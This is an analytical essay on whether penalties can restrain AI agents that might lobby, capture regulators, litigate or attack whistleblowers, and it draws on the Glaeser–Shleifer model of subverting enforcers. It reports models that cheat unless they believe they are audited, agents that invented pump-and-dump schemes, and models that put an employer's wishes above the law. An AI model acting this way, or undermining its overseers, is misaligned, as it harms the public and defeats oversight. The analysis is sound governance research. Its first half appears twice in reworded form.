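# AI agents influencing the legal and market institutions meant to constrain them

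## What has to hold for a penalty to restrain an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as sending messages, trading or publishing. Its operator is the person or company that runs it or profits from it, including the company that developed it. Much thinking about how to govern AI agents starts from the tools that societies already use on people and companies, such as fines, damages, lost sales and bad ratings. These are external incentives, meaning rewards and penalties that come from outside the agent. They depend on institutions, meaning the legislatures, regulators, courts, markets and reputation systems that set or apply them. But agents and their operators can also influence those institutions, and how much restraint remains when they do is an open question.

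An AI agent that manages a factory and has instructions to keep costs down could save $1 million a year by dumping waste water in the river instead of filtering it. One way to prevent this is an external incentive, such as a fine from a regulator that discovers the dumping. Another is an impact measure, a term in the agent's own objective that penalises it for how much its actions change the world, or what can be achieved in it, compared with a baseline such as the agent having done nothing. Polluting the river would then lower the agent's score whether or not the regulator found out. In principle, persuading the regulator to look elsewhere would also lower the score, because that is also a side effect, a change that the task did not require.

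### The deterrence condition

The classical account of when a fine works comes from the economist Gary Becker, writing in 1968. As Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, summarise it, a rational actor complies when the expected penalty exceeds the expected benefit of breaking the rule. Write p for the probability that a violation ends in a penalty, F for the size of the penalty and G for the gain. Deterrence then requires

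p × F > G

Suppose the probability of being fined, p, is 0.4 and the fine, F, is $4 million. The expected penalty of $1.6 million exceeds the $1 million the factory saves by dumping, so an agent that minimises expected cost will filter the water. If p were only 0.2, the expected penalty would be $0.8 million and the agent would dump. The regulator could restore the incentive to filter by raising the fine to $8 million. The same calculation applies to market penalties, where p is the chance that customers find out and F is the value of the sales the company loses if they do.

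In this example, the regulator sets p and F, and the agent takes them as given, just as it takes the price of a filter as given. It chooses only whether to dump. The condition is sound under that assumption, but it doesn't cover an agent that can change p or F.

Whether today's systems follow the condition even when both terms are fixed is partly an empirical question. Okamoto and colleagues had twelve language models act as a purchasing assistant at a simulated company and choose a toner cartridge supplier under a state rule about environmentally certified suppliers. The cheapest uncertified supplier charged $2,800 and the cheapest certified one $5,200, so a violation saved $2,400. One version of the prompt described an audit as unlikely and the fine as $2,400, while another described an audit as likely and the fine as $7,200. An actor of Becker's kind should ignore the $2,400 fine, because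 it would only cancel the saving even if the state caught every violation. The same actor should obey the rule under the $7,200 fine once the chance of paying it exceeds one in three.

Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, complied every time when the prompt worded the rule as a command and mentioned no fine. Its compliance fell to 34% with a small fine and returned to 100% with a large one, so the small fine worked worse than no fine. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had found the same effect at daycare centres, where parents came later once there was a fine for lateness, apparently because they saw the fine as a price. Other models' compliance depended much less on the size of the fine. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B complied in every trial under the command, with or without the small fine, while GLM 4.7 Flash did not comply reliably at any level of enforcement. Each percentage rests on at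 most 25 trials, so small differences mean little, but a fall from 100% to 34% is much larger than chance variation would explain.

The probability term gives similarly mixed results. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents were told that a human auditor reviews every change they make to a file. Cheating fell overall, but by less than the preregistered threshold, and most of the fall came from one model, GPT-5.6. The DeepSeek and Qwen models did not react. In an extension of the experiment, Kimi K3's cheating rate fell from 95% to 43%. It seems that p has to be a probability the agent believes in and acts on, which an announcement alone does not guarantee.

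### Three ways to weaken the condition

The probability p is the product of two others, the chance that someone detects the dumping and the chance that a detected violation ends in a fine. If these are 0.5 and 0.8, p is the 0.4 used above. The expected penalty is the product of these two probabilities and the size of the fine, and halving any of the three would make dumping profitable.

| What changes | Typical means | Chance of detection | Chance that a fine follows | Fine | Expected penalty |
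|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 0.5 | 0.8 | $4m | $1.6m |
| The rule | Lobbying, capture of the rule-maker | 0.5 | 0.8 | $2m | $0.8m |
| The decision in one case | Litigation, capture of the enforcer | 0.5 | 0.4 | $4m | $0.8m |
| The information | Price manipulation, attacks on reputation | 0.25 | 0.8 | $4m | $0.8m |

Changing the rule is the most thorough of these, because a new rule covers every later violation and can make the dumping lawful. The usual way to do this is lobbying. According to *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025), in early economic models, agencies protected industries in return for political support, while in later ones, lobbying is a strategic exchange of resources and information. The later models fit AI agents better, because an agent has no vote to offer but can produce a lot of plausible technical argument for an understaffed regulator.

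Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates rather than the public's, can affect a rule or its enforcement. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broader definition of capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. It also gives reasons to expect capture in AI, where the technology changes quickly, the industry knows more than its regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt points out that an AI agent that helps write or enforce the law would itself be subject to some of that law. He imagines an agent that drafts lenient cryptocurrency regulations, or enforces existing ones loosely, because they restrict its own transactions. This would not require outside influence on the regulator, because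 the agent would already be working there.

Litigation usually leaves the rule alone and goes after the decision. The factory's lawyers dispute the water samples, appeal, and settle for less. The published fine is still $4 million, and an analyst who looked only at the statute book would see no change. (A lawsuit can also ask a court to strike down the rule, and then it belongs in the row above.)

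The last route is to influence what regulators, courts, investors and customers know. A chemist who measures the river and publishes the results raises the chance of detection, and an attack on her reputation lowers it again because fewer people will believe her. Share prices also carry information. When investors expect a large fine, they sell the company's shares and the price falls, so anyone who props up the price hides that warning from everybody else. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a related weakness in markets where AI agents do the buying. The agents' mistakes distort prices little if each buyer is small and the errors are independent and average out. But if a third party manipulates the agents' choices, prices may stop reflecting what people want.

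A single campaign can use several routes. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that outside groups could use AI to influence or capture agencies, building on existing AI astroturfing (faking grassroots support). Astroturfing corrupts an agency's information about public opinion in order to get a different rule. The table's three rows are best read as places where the condition can fail, and the same conduct may weaken it in two of them.

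### Who is doing the influencing

Suppose the river inspectorate loses a third of its budget after a public campaign against it. The company's directors may have hired lobbyists and a publicity firm, without using AI. They may have ordered the agent to run the campaign. Or the agent, told only to cut costs, may have run it after working out that a weak inspectorate would cost the company less than a filter.

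The damage to the inspectorate is the same in each case, but the remedies differ. An impact measure cannot restrain directors who act without an agent. If they order an agent to act, the measure would put the agent in conflict with its operator, who has every reason to switch the measure off. A fine on the company would then reach the right people, if some institution could still impose it. When the agent acts on its own, an impact measure addresses the source of the conduct, while a fine falls on people who did not choose that conduct and may not have been able to foresee it.

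There is some evidence that agents go beyond their instructions in this way. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites work by David Byrd in which agents trained to trade stocks developed pump-and-dump schemes, pushing up a share's price in order to sell it, though no human had asked them to. There is also evidence that agents put the operator's wishes ahead of the law. When Okamoto and colleagues added a board policy that put cost first, five of their twelve models chose a certified supplier in 4% of trials or fewer, however large the fine. A large fine would have cost the company more than it saved and so should have deterred the models, but they seem to have followed the company's stated wish over its financial interest.

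Real cases will often fall between an operator directing the conduct and an agent choosing it alone. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) treats the relation as what economists call a principal-agent problem, which arises when one party acts for another with its own information and discretion. Its example is an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The operator has chosen the goal, but the agent has to choose nearly everything else. If the agent then starts lobbying the platform for better terms, it wouldn't be quite right to attribute the lobbying to either one alone, and it would help to see the instructions and know who approved what.

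### The case for relying on incentives

Arbel and colleagues think that law can restrain AI agents directly, even if the agents lack good values, consciousness and respect for the law. An agent is useful because it pursues a goal and adapts to obstacles. If one tool is slow, for example, it finds another. They argue that a competent agent will treat a legal penalty as another obstacle and avoid conduct that would incur it. For this to work, the penalty has to interfere with the agent's goal, and the agent has to learn of the penalty while working.

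The penalty also has to fall on the agent responsible. If Anna takes the blame for whatever her identical twin Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishment will never deter Betty. AI agents can copy themselves, split, merge and disappear, so a court could easily punish the wrong one.

The proposed solution is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which identifiable people own and AI systems run. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Each of its acts has to carry a secure digital certificate, and the law attributes any act with that certificate to the company, whichever system performed it. The owners can lose what they have invested, and more under existing doctrines if, for example, they use the company to mask fraud. The AI managers need the company's money, above all to pay for computing power, without which they cannot pursue any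 goal. When the company pays damages for harm it has caused, they have less to spend. They therefore have reason to take precautions and to give wide powers only to systems that share their goals, and companies that choose those systems badly run out of money.

On this view, A-corps would also help protect the legal system. An AI system might behave well only until it is strong enough to stop doing so. Arbel and colleagues answer that in a world with many A-corps, many parties would profit from trade and legal order, and they would have their own reasons to act together against any party that threatened that order.

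Kolt is more doubtful about sanctions. In *Superintelligence and Law* he argues that developers may not want to build in sanctions that lose them business, that people may be unable to disable agents more capable than themselves, and that the agents' motives may differ too much from ours for threats to work. The purchasing experiment gives mixed evidence. Several models responded to fines, as they must for the incentive argument to hold, but some ignored them and some treated a small fine as permission. A defender of the incentive argument could fairly reply that it concerns competent agents, and that agents are becoming more competent.

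I think the more serious difficulty appears if the argument succeeds.

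## What has to hold for a penalty to restrain an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as sending messages, trading or publishing. Its operator is the person or company that runs it or profits from it, including its developer. Much thinking about governing AI agents starts from the tools already used on people and companies, such as fines, damages, lost sales and bad ratings. These are external incentives, meaning rewards and penalties from outside the agent. They depend on institutions, which here means the legislatures, regulators, courts, markets and reputation systems that set or apply them. But agents and their operators can also influence these institutions, and it is an open question how much the incentives still restrain them when they do.

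Suppose an AI agent manages a factory and has been told to keep costs down. Filtering the waste water costs $1 million a year, and dumping it in the river costs nothing. One way to prevent the dumping is an external incentive, such as a regulator fining the company when it finds out. Another is an impact measure, a term in the agent's own objective that penalises it for how much its actions change the world, or what anyone can achieve in it, compared with a baseline such as the agent having done nothing. Killing the river would then lower the agent's score even if no inspector came. In principle, persuading the inspectors to look elsewhere would lower it too, because that is also a side effect, meaning a change that the task did not call for.

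### The deterrence condition

The classical account of when a fine works comes from the economist Gary Becker, writing in 1968. As Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, summarise it, a rational actor complies when the expected penalty exceeds the expected benefit of breaking the rule. Write p for the probability that a violation ends in a penalty, F for the size of the penalty and G for the gain. Deterrence then requires

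p × F > G

Suppose the factory saves $1 million by dumping unfiltered water, the probability p of being fined for it is 0.4, and the fine F is $4 million. The expected penalty is $1.6 million, which exceeds the saving, so an agent that minimises expected cost will filter the water. If p were only 0.2, the expected penalty would be $0.8 million and the agent would dump. The regulator could restore the expected penalty to $1.6 million by raising the fine to $8 million. The same arithmetic applies to penalties that no official imposes, such as lost sales. In that case, p is the probability that customers find out about the dumping, and F is the value of the sales the company loses if they do.

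In this example, the regulator sets p and F, and the agent takes them as given, much as it takes the price of a filter as given. The agent chooses only whether to dump. The condition is sound under that assumption, but it doesn't cover an agent that can change p or F.

Experiments can partly answer whether today's systems follow the condition even when both terms are fixed. Okamoto and colleagues had twelve language models act as a purchasing assistant at a simulated company and choose a supplier of toner cartridges under a state rule about environmentally certified suppliers. The cheapest uncertified supplier charged $2,800 and the cheapest certified one $5,200, so a violation saved $2,400. One version of the prompt described an audit as unlikely and the fine as $2,400, while another described an audit as likely and the fine as $7,200. An actor who behaves as Becker's model predicts should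 break the rule when the fine is $2,400, because the fine would only cancel the saving even if the state caught every violation. The same actor should comply when the fine is $7,200 once the chance of paying it exceeds one in three.

Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, behaved roughly like that, except that a small fine worked worse than none. When the prompt worded the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, the model complied every time. Its compliance fell to 34% with the small fine and returned to 100% with the large one. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found the same effect in a study of daycare, where parents came late more often once they faced a fine for it, because they read the fine as a price. Other models were much less sensitive to the numbers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B complied in every trial under the command, with or without the small fine, while GLM 4.7 Flash did not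 comply reliably at any level of enforcement. Each percentage comes from at most 25 trials, so small differences mean little, but a fall from 100% to 34% is far too large to be noise.

Evidence on the probability term, p, is similarly mixed. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), some agents received a note saying that a human auditor reviews every file change. Cheating fell overall, but by less than the preregistered threshold, and the effect was concentrated in one model, GPT-5.6. The DeepSeek and Qwen models did not react. Kimi K3, tested in an extension, went from cheating 95% of the time to 43%. It seems that p has to be a probability the agent believes and acts on, which an announcement alone does not guarantee.

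### Three ways to weaken the condition

The probability p can be split in two. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that someone detects the dumping and a 0.8 chance that a detected violation ends in a fine, which multiply to the 0.4 used above. The expected penalty is then the product of these two probabilities and the size of the fine. Halving any one of the three is enough to make dumping profitable, if the halving itself costs little.

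| What changes | Typical means | Chance of detection | Chance that a fine follows | Fine | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.5 | 0.8 | $4m | $1.6m |
| The rule | Lobbying, capture of the rule-maker | 0.5 | 0.8 | $2m | $0.8m |
| The decision in one case | Litigation, capture of the enforcer | 0.5 | 0.4 | $4m | $0.8m |
| The information | Price manipulation, attacks on reputation | 0.25 | 0.8 | $4m | $0.8m |

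Changing the rule is the most thorough of these, since a new rule applies to every later case and can make the dumping lawful. The usual way to change a rule is to lobby. *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025) reports that early economic models had agencies protecting industries in return for political support, while later ones treat lobbying as a strategic exchange of resources and information. The later models fit AI agents better, because an agent has no vote to offer but can produce plausible technical arguments in bulk for a regulator short of staff.

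Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates rather than the public's, can affect either the rules or their enforcement. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's wider definition of capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. Its reasons to expect capture in AI are that the technology changes quickly, the industry knows more than its regulators, and resources are highly concentrated. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt points out that an AI agent that helps write or enforce the law may also be subject to it. He imagines an agent that drafts lenient cryptocurrency regulations, or enforces existing ones loosely, because strict regulation would obstruct its own transactions. No outside party would need to capture the regulator in that case, because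 the agent would already be part of it.

Litigation usually leaves the rule alone and goes after the decision. The factory's lawyers dispute the water samples, appeal, and settle for less. The published fine is still $4 million, and an analyst who looked only at the statute book would see no change. (A lawsuit can also ask a court to strike down the rule, and then it belongs with lobbying.)

What regulators, courts, investors and customers know can also be influenced. If a chemist measures pollution in a river and publishes the results, the polluter is more likely to be caught. An attack on her reputation makes that less likely, because fewer people will believe her. Share prices also carry information. Investors who expect a large fine sell the company's shares, which lowers the price, and someone who props up the price hides that warning from everybody else. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield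 and Koh, 2025) describes a related weakness in markets where AI agents do the buying. If each buyer is small and the agents' errors are independent, the errors average out and distort prices little. But if a third party manipulates the agents' choices, prices may stop reflecting what people want.

A single campaign can do several of these things at once. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that outside groups could use AI to influence or capture agencies, building on the existing use of AI for astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. Astroturfing gives an agency false information about public opinion, usually to get a different rule.

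### Who is doing the influencing

Suppose the river inspectorate loses a third of its budget after a public campaign against it. The company's directors may have hired lobbyists and a publicity firm, without using AI. They may have ordered the agent to run the campaign. Or the agent, told only to cut costs, may have worked out for itself that weakening the inspectorate would cost the company less than installing a filter.

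The damage to the inspectorate is the same whether directors act without an agent, directors order an agent to act, or an agent acts on its own, but the remedies differ. An impact measure can do nothing about directors who act without an agent. If they give the order and the agent carries it out, the measure would set the agent against its own operator, who has every reason to switch it off. When directors are responsible, a fine on the company would penalize them, provided some institution could still impose it. When the agent acts on its own, an impact measure addresses the source of the conduct, whereas a fine falls on people who did not choose that conduct and may not have been able to foresee it.

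Some evidence suggests that agents go beyond their instructions in this way. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites work by David Byrd in which agents trained to trade stocks developed pump-and-dump schemes, which inflate a share's price in order to sell it, though no human had asked for them. Other evidence suggests that agents put the operator's wishes above the law. When Okamoto and colleagues added a board policy that put cost first, five of their twelve models chose a certified supplier in at most 4% of trials, however large the fine. This is odd for deterrence, because the large fine would probably have cost the company more than it saved. The models seem to have neglected the company's interest by following its stated wish.

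Real cases will often fall somewhere between the operator's act and the agent's. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) treats the relation between them as a principal-agent problem, which arises when one party acts for another with its own information and discretion. The paper's example is an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. The operator has chosen the goal, and the agent has to choose nearly everything else. If the agent then starts lobbying the platform for better terms, it would not be quite right to attribute the lobbying to either one alone, and one would want to see the instructions and know who approved what.

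### The case for relying on incentives

Arbel and colleagues think that law can restrain AI agents directly, even if the agents aren't conscious and have neither good values nor respect for the law. An agent is useful because it pursues a goal and adapts to obstacles, for example by switching tools when one is slow. They argue that a legal penalty is another obstacle, so a competent agent will avoid conduct that would be penalized. For this to work, the penalty has to interfere with the agent's goal, and the agent has to learn of the penalty while it is working.

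The penalty also has to fall on the agent responsible, which is harder to ensure than it sounds. In one example, Anna takes the blame for whatever her identical twin Betty does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. AI agents can copy themselves, split, merge and disappear, so a court could easily punish the wrong one.

Their solution is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, owned by identifiable people and run by AI systems. It can hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. Each of its acts must carry a secure digital certificate, and the law attributes any act with that certificate to the company, whichever system performed it. The owners can lose what they have invested, and more under existing doctrines if, for example, they use the company to mask fraud. The AI managers need the company's money, above all for computing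 power, which they need to pursue any goal. If the company causes harm, it pays damages and the managers have less to spend. They therefore have reason to take precautions and to give wide powers only to systems that share their goals, since a company whose managers choose badly will run out of money.

Some AI safety researchers worry that an AI system might behave well only until it is strong enough to misbehave. Arbel and colleagues argue that A-corps would also help protect the legal system from this, because a world with many A-corps would have many parties that profit from trade and legal order, and these would have their own reasons to act together against one that threatened it.

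Kolt is more doubtful about sanctions. In *Superintelligence and Law* he argues that developers may not want to build in sanctions that cost them business, that people may be unable to disable agents more capable than themselves, and that the agents' motives may differ too much from human ones for threats to work. The purchasing experiment gives mixed evidence. Several models responded to fines, as the incentive argument predicts, but some ignored them and some treated a small fine as permission. A defender of the incentive argument could fairly reply that it concerns competent agents, and that agents are becoming more competent.

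If the argument succeeds, it raises a more serious difficulty, because an agent competent enough to respond to p and F is presumably competent enough to notice that it can alter them. Damages and lobbying are paid from the same account, and managers who guard the company's resources will choose whichever is cheaper. An A-corp needs the power to sue to enforce its contracts, and that power would also let it challenge a regulator. An interest in legal order is also fairly narrow. A factory needs courts that enforce its contracts, but neither it nor the other factories on its river need a river inspectorate. A fishery downstream might defend the inspectorate, so the outcome would depend on who had more at stake and more to spend. Kolt notes that legal recognition of the corporation produced powerful entities able to shape law to their own, sometimes anti-social, ends, and he thinks AI agents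 with broad legal rights could do the same.

Arbel and colleagues do address a related worry, that successful A-corps would accumulate wealth and gradually disempower humanity. They argue that the returns from automation may otherwise go to the few companies that own the technology, whereas a state can tax an A-corp and redistribute the proceeds. They also argue that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Voters could keep AI out of critical sectors, tie the permitted size of an A-corp to its record, or require developers to vary their training methods so that AI systems do not all end up with the same goals.

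That reply assumes intact political institutions. A legislature has to pass each of those measures and an agency has to apply it, and a wealthy A-corp or its owners would have reason to influence both. One reason the same article gives for making AI agents themselves liable is that the humans behind them may be "politically insulated from accountability". An A-corp with enough money could seek the same insulation. People could still vote for a size limit, but it would not restrain the A-corp if the agency that measures size relied on the A-corp's own figures.

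## When defeating the enforcer costs less than the fine

A company that cares only about money will spend $2 million to escape a $4 million fine. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) presents an economic model of this comparison, which the usual deterrence condition leaves out. The paper uses "subversion" to mean escaping a penalty by spending on pressure against whoever enforces it. That pressure may be unlawful, such as a bribe or a threat, or lawful, such as years of delay in court. The paper is about railways and oil companies and does not discuss AI.

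### American courts in the Gilded Age

During the Gilded Age, the decades after the Civil War, the United States had few regulatory agencies. People sued for damages when a passing train burned their crops or a machine crushed their hand. In principle, the prospect of paying made companies careful. Courts also defended this arrangement against early attempts at regulation. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract.

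Large companies often got away without paying. They had better lawyers than the people suing them and enough money to drag out a case for years. They also influenced who became a judge through the party machines that controlled nominations. Some also broke the law. The journalist Henry Demarest Lloyd, writing in 1894, accused Standard Oil of bribing and intimidating witnesses, putting political pressure on judges, and stealing evidence. When Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould fought over the Erie railroad, each acquired his own judges, and the New York legislature sold its decision to Gould, who bribed more legislators at higher prices. When a prosecutor named Folk began jailing corrupt officials in St Louis, the local machine planned to offer him a future reward, threaten him, have detectives investigate his past, and pay witnesses to stay out of town until the grand jury had disbanded.

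By 1900, industrial accidents killed about 35,000 people a year. Studies that Glaeser and Shleifer cite found that the families of workers killed on the job received eight months' pay on average, and about 40% received nothing. Those figures alone don't prove that money had corrupted the courts, because legal rules also barred many claims. Workers could recover nothing if they or a colleague had been careless, but manufacturers had pressed for those rules too.

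Between 1887 and 1917, Congress and the states gave much of this work to regulators, starting with railway prices and moving on to food, medicines and banking. Older explanations of regulation don't fit this timing well. Richard Posner had argued that the fixed cost of lawsuits was a reason to regulate, and Steven Shavell had given the same role to defendants too poor to pay damages. But cases were getting larger and companies richer, so by either explanation the country should have relied more on its courts.

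### The model

A firm of scale S, measured for example in units of output, can take a precaution against accidents that costs C per unit, or SC in all. The precaution lowers the probability of an accident from P1 to P2. An accident does harm of D per unit, or SD in all. Glaeser and Shleifer compare three ways to make the firm take the precaution. They call the payment a fine, F, even where a court would call it damages.

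- Regulation: the law requires the precaution, and an inspector discovers its absence with probability p, whether or not there has been an accident.
- Negligence: the firm pays if it has an accident and had not taken the precaution.
- Strict liability: the firm pays for every accident, however careful it was.

The minimum fine that makes it worthwhile for a firm to take care depends on the regime. Under regulation, a careless firm expects to pay pF, and the precaution costs SC, so the fine has to be at least SC/p. Under negligence, a careless firm expects to pay P1 × F, so the minimum is SC/P1. Strict liability needs the largest fine, because careful firms also pay for their accidents. Taking care only reduces the expected payment from P1 × F to P2 × F, and that reduction has to cover the cost of the precaution, so the minimum is SC/(P1 − P2).

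Regulation needs the smallest fine only because Glaeser and Shleifer assume that an inspector is more likely to notice a missing precaution than the firm is to have an accident (p > P1). This is reasonable for a precaution like a machine guard, which an inspector can see and a worker can report, but less so for precautions that are hard to observe.

Now let the firm fight back. It can impose a cost A on the judge or inspector by attacking his character, complaining to his superiors, intimidating him, delaying the case, or funding his political opponents. Doing this costs the firm K(A). The enforcer gets some benefit B from applying the law, which might be a clear conscience or a better career. If A is at least as large as B, he gives way. A firm that wants to win will therefore buy pressure of exactly A = B and no more, and its cost is

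X = K(B)

A firm that faces a fine F can instead pay X, the price of defeating the enforcer, and it does so whenever F is larger than X. No fine can therefore cost the firm more than X, and a regime can work only if its minimum fine is below X.

Suppose S = 10, C = 1, P1 = 0.10, P2 = 0.05 and p = 0.5, with money in thousands of dollars. The precaution costs 10. The minimum fines are 10/0.5 = 20 for regulation, 10/0.10 = 100 for negligence, and 10/0.05 = 200 for strict liability. For a firm twice as large, the minimum fines double to 40, 200 and 400.

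| Cost of defeating the enforcer (X) | Regimes that work when S = 10 | Regimes that work when S = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | Regulation, negligence, strict liability | Regulation, negligence |
| 150 | Regulation, negligence | Regulation |
| 50 | Regulation | Regulation |
| 15 | None | None |

Regulation holds up longer in this example because the inspector finds a missing precaution half the time, while a careless firm has an accident only one time in ten. Courts have to make up for that rarity with a larger fine, which gives the firm more reason to fight it. The inspector is no more honest than the judge, since X is the same for both.

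### When a workable regime is worth having

A regime can make firms take precautions and still do more harm than good. A precaution is worth its cost only if (P1 − P2) × D > C. In the example, D must exceed 20 per unit, so an accident must cause harm of more than 200.

There is a further complication, which is that some firms gain nothing from the precaution. Their accident probability, Pα, is the same with or without it. An inspector cannot tell them from the others, so regulation makes everyone pay. If πα is the share of firms for which the precaution is useless, regulation is better than doing nothing only when

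D > C / ((1 − πα)(P1 − P2))

If half of all firms are of this kind, D in the example has to exceed 40 instead of 20. Below 40, the wasted precautions cost more than the accidents that regulation prevents.

Courts can avoid this waste. Under strict liability, a firm that can't reduce its accidents pays the same with or without the precaution, so it doesn't take it. Negligence can also separate the two kinds of firm, but only if Pα is below P1. With Pα = 0.04, a fine between 100 and 250 makes the precaution worthwhile only for firms whose accidents it would reduce, provided the fine stays below X. With Pα = 0.20, any fine large enough to make those firms take the precaution also makes the others take it, even though it does nothing for them. In that case, negligence does no better than regulation and requires a larger fine.

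This is why Glaeser and Shleifer prefer to rely on courts when courts are hard to subvert, on regulators when the cost of subversion is intermediate and the harm is large, and on no rule at all when that cost is very low. A rule that firms can cheaply defeat does not reduce accidents, and it adds the cost of defeating it. Their example is Russia, which set up an anti-monopoly commission in 1992 under pressure from Western donors. The commission was too weak to challenge large enterprises, so it compiled lists of small firms, such as bakeries, that might abuse their local market power. The owners often had to pay bribes to get off the lists.

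For the middle case, they compare the Polish and Czech stock markets in the 1990s. Poland created an independent securities commission with strict rules, and its market grew quickly. The Czech government expected its courts to deal with fraud, and its market collapsed. This fits the model, although two countries are too few to separate the regulator's effect from the effects of other differences between them.

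### What happens when the fine goes up

Becker thought a government could save money on enforcement by catching few offenders and fining them heavily, because investigations cost money and large fines do not. Glaeser and Shleifer think this will rarely work, because defendants will spend enormous sums to subvert such penalties and may well succeed.

Suppose the firm with S = 10 has X = 50. With p = 0.5 and a fine of 24, the expected penalty is 12, which is more than the precaution costs, so the firm is careful. If the government then saves money on inspectors, so that p falls to 0.1, and raises the fine to 120, the nominal expected penalty is still 12. But the firm will never spend more than 50 to deal with a fine, so carelessness costs it only 5 on average, and it drops the precaution.

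Glaeser and Shleifer give the example of a fugitive financier who offered the US government $100 million to settle the charges against him. The Justice Department refused because it wanted him to stand trial. President Clinton later pardoned him, after his former wife had given a few million dollars to the Clinton presidential library. Glaeser and Shleifer interpret the gift as having secured the pardon. If they are right, the pardon cost a small fraction of what he had offered to pay.

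They also make a stronger claim, that raising fines makes good conduct less likely. This doesn't follow if the firm pays for pressure only after an enforcer has caught it. With p still at 0.5 and a fine of 120, the firm would expect carelessness to cost it 25, and it would go on taking the precaution. The excess fine is wasted, but it doesn't undo the deterrence that was already there. (It can hurt victims, though. Suppose X is 250 and an accident does harm of 300. Under strict liability, an award of 240 is enough to keep the firm careful, and the victim receives it. If the court awards the full 300, the firm spends 250 on fighting the award and the victim gets nothing.)

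The stronger claim holds in some cases if the firm builds its capacity for pressure in advance and can then use it at no further cost. Glaeser and Shleifer assume this, and they compare the capacity to armaments. Consider strict liability with the minimum fine of 200, and a capacity that costs 50. A careful firm spends 10 on the precaution and expects to pay another 10 in fines for the accidents it still has, so it won't spend 50 to avoid a total of 20. If the fine rises to 1,000, the careful firm's expected costs rise to 60, and buying the capacity becomes cheaper. Once the firm has the capacity, it can avoid a fine of any size, so it has no reason to take the precaution, and its accident rate doubles from 5% to 10%.

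But the assumption that firms pay in advance fits poorly with the rest of the model. A firm that pays in advance should compare X with everything it expects to lose, whereas Glaeser and Shleifer compare X with a single fine. Under regulation, the firm with S = 10 would not pay 15 in advance to avoid a precaution that costs 10, so regulation would restrain it even in the bottom row of the table. The firm with S = 20 would still pay, because its precaution costs 20. The table describes a firm that starts paying once it is in trouble. Actual companies hire lawyers after an accident and also cultivate politicians before one. Paying in advance is more worthwhile when the benefit lasts, since a capacity that costs 15 and works for two years is cheaper than two years of precautions at 10 each.

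### Why size helps

The cost of precaution, the harm from accidents and the necessary fines all grow with the size of the firm, but Glaeser and Shleifer assume that X, the cost of defeating the enforcer, does not. A judge's career, for example, is worth the same to him whether the defendant owns one mill or twenty.

When fines work, a firm's size makes no difference, because a firm twice as large pays twice as much. But subverting enforcement costs a fixed amount X, so a firm of size S pays only X/S per unit of output. This gives firms a reason to grow even if growth doesn't make them more efficient. Three firms with S = 10 and X = 50 will each take precautions under a regulatory fine of 20. If they merge, the minimum fine needed to make the combined firm take precautions is 60. Defeating the inspector would still cost only 50, so no regime in the model can restrain the firm. Glaeser and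 Shleifer suggest that some of the railway systems and trusts of the period may have formed partly to gain this kind of political power.

Most accidents were small even when the companies were large, but the stakes in a single case still grew with the size of the company. If a steel mill conceded liability to one injured worker, it became vulnerable to claims over every similar accident, so it could have reason to corrupt a court over that one case.

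American firms did grow. A large but incomplete survey in 1832 found 106 manufacturing firms with assets above $100,000, and by 1917 there were 278 firms with more than $20 million. Glaeser and Shleifer read the reforms of the period as attempts either to raise X or to reduce S. Civil service reform made officials less dependent on the party machines, and the power to recall judges meant that those who gave in risked removal. Breaking up trusts, the approach Woodrow Wilson favored, reduced S directly.

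There is an exception to the advantage of size. When two giants fight each other, as Vanderbilt and Gould did, a judge or legislator can sell to the higher bidder, and the price rises with the stakes. Glaeser, Scheinkman and Shleifer (2002), in *The Injustice of Inequality*, developed this into a model of its own. Both litigants offer the judge a secret bribe, and each has some power to punish a judge who takes the money and then rules the other way. If V is what the judge gains from ruling correctly, a wronged plaintiff wins only when

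V > (defendant's power) − (plaintiff's power)

With V = 3, a defendant with power 10 defeats a plaintiff with power 2 but loses to a plaintiff with power 8. A victim who is weak enough expects to lose and does not sue, so strong parties can harm weak ones without consequence. More honest judges narrow the range of victims whom the strong can safely harm. The authors also find that inequality is more closely associated with slow growth in countries with a weaker rule of law. This is consistent with the theory but can't establish which causes which, and they think that injustice also produces inequality.

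### Objections

Regulators can be subverted too. In *Shleifer's Failure*, a review of the book in which Shleifer later collected this work, Klick (2013) objects that the theory never explains why industrialists rich enough to dominate the courts could not also dominate the regulators. He adds that regulators have weak incentives, that some hope for jobs in the industry they oversee, and that companies deal with them repeatedly.

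In the model, a regulator can be easier to subvert than a judge and still work better, because companies gain less by escaping a smaller fine. In the example, negligence works only if X, the cost of defeating the enforcer, is above 100, while regulation works only if X is above 20. A regulator who costs 25 to defeat will therefore do better than a court that costs 90. But a regulator whom companies can defeat for less than a fifth of the price of a judge could easily be the weaker of the two.

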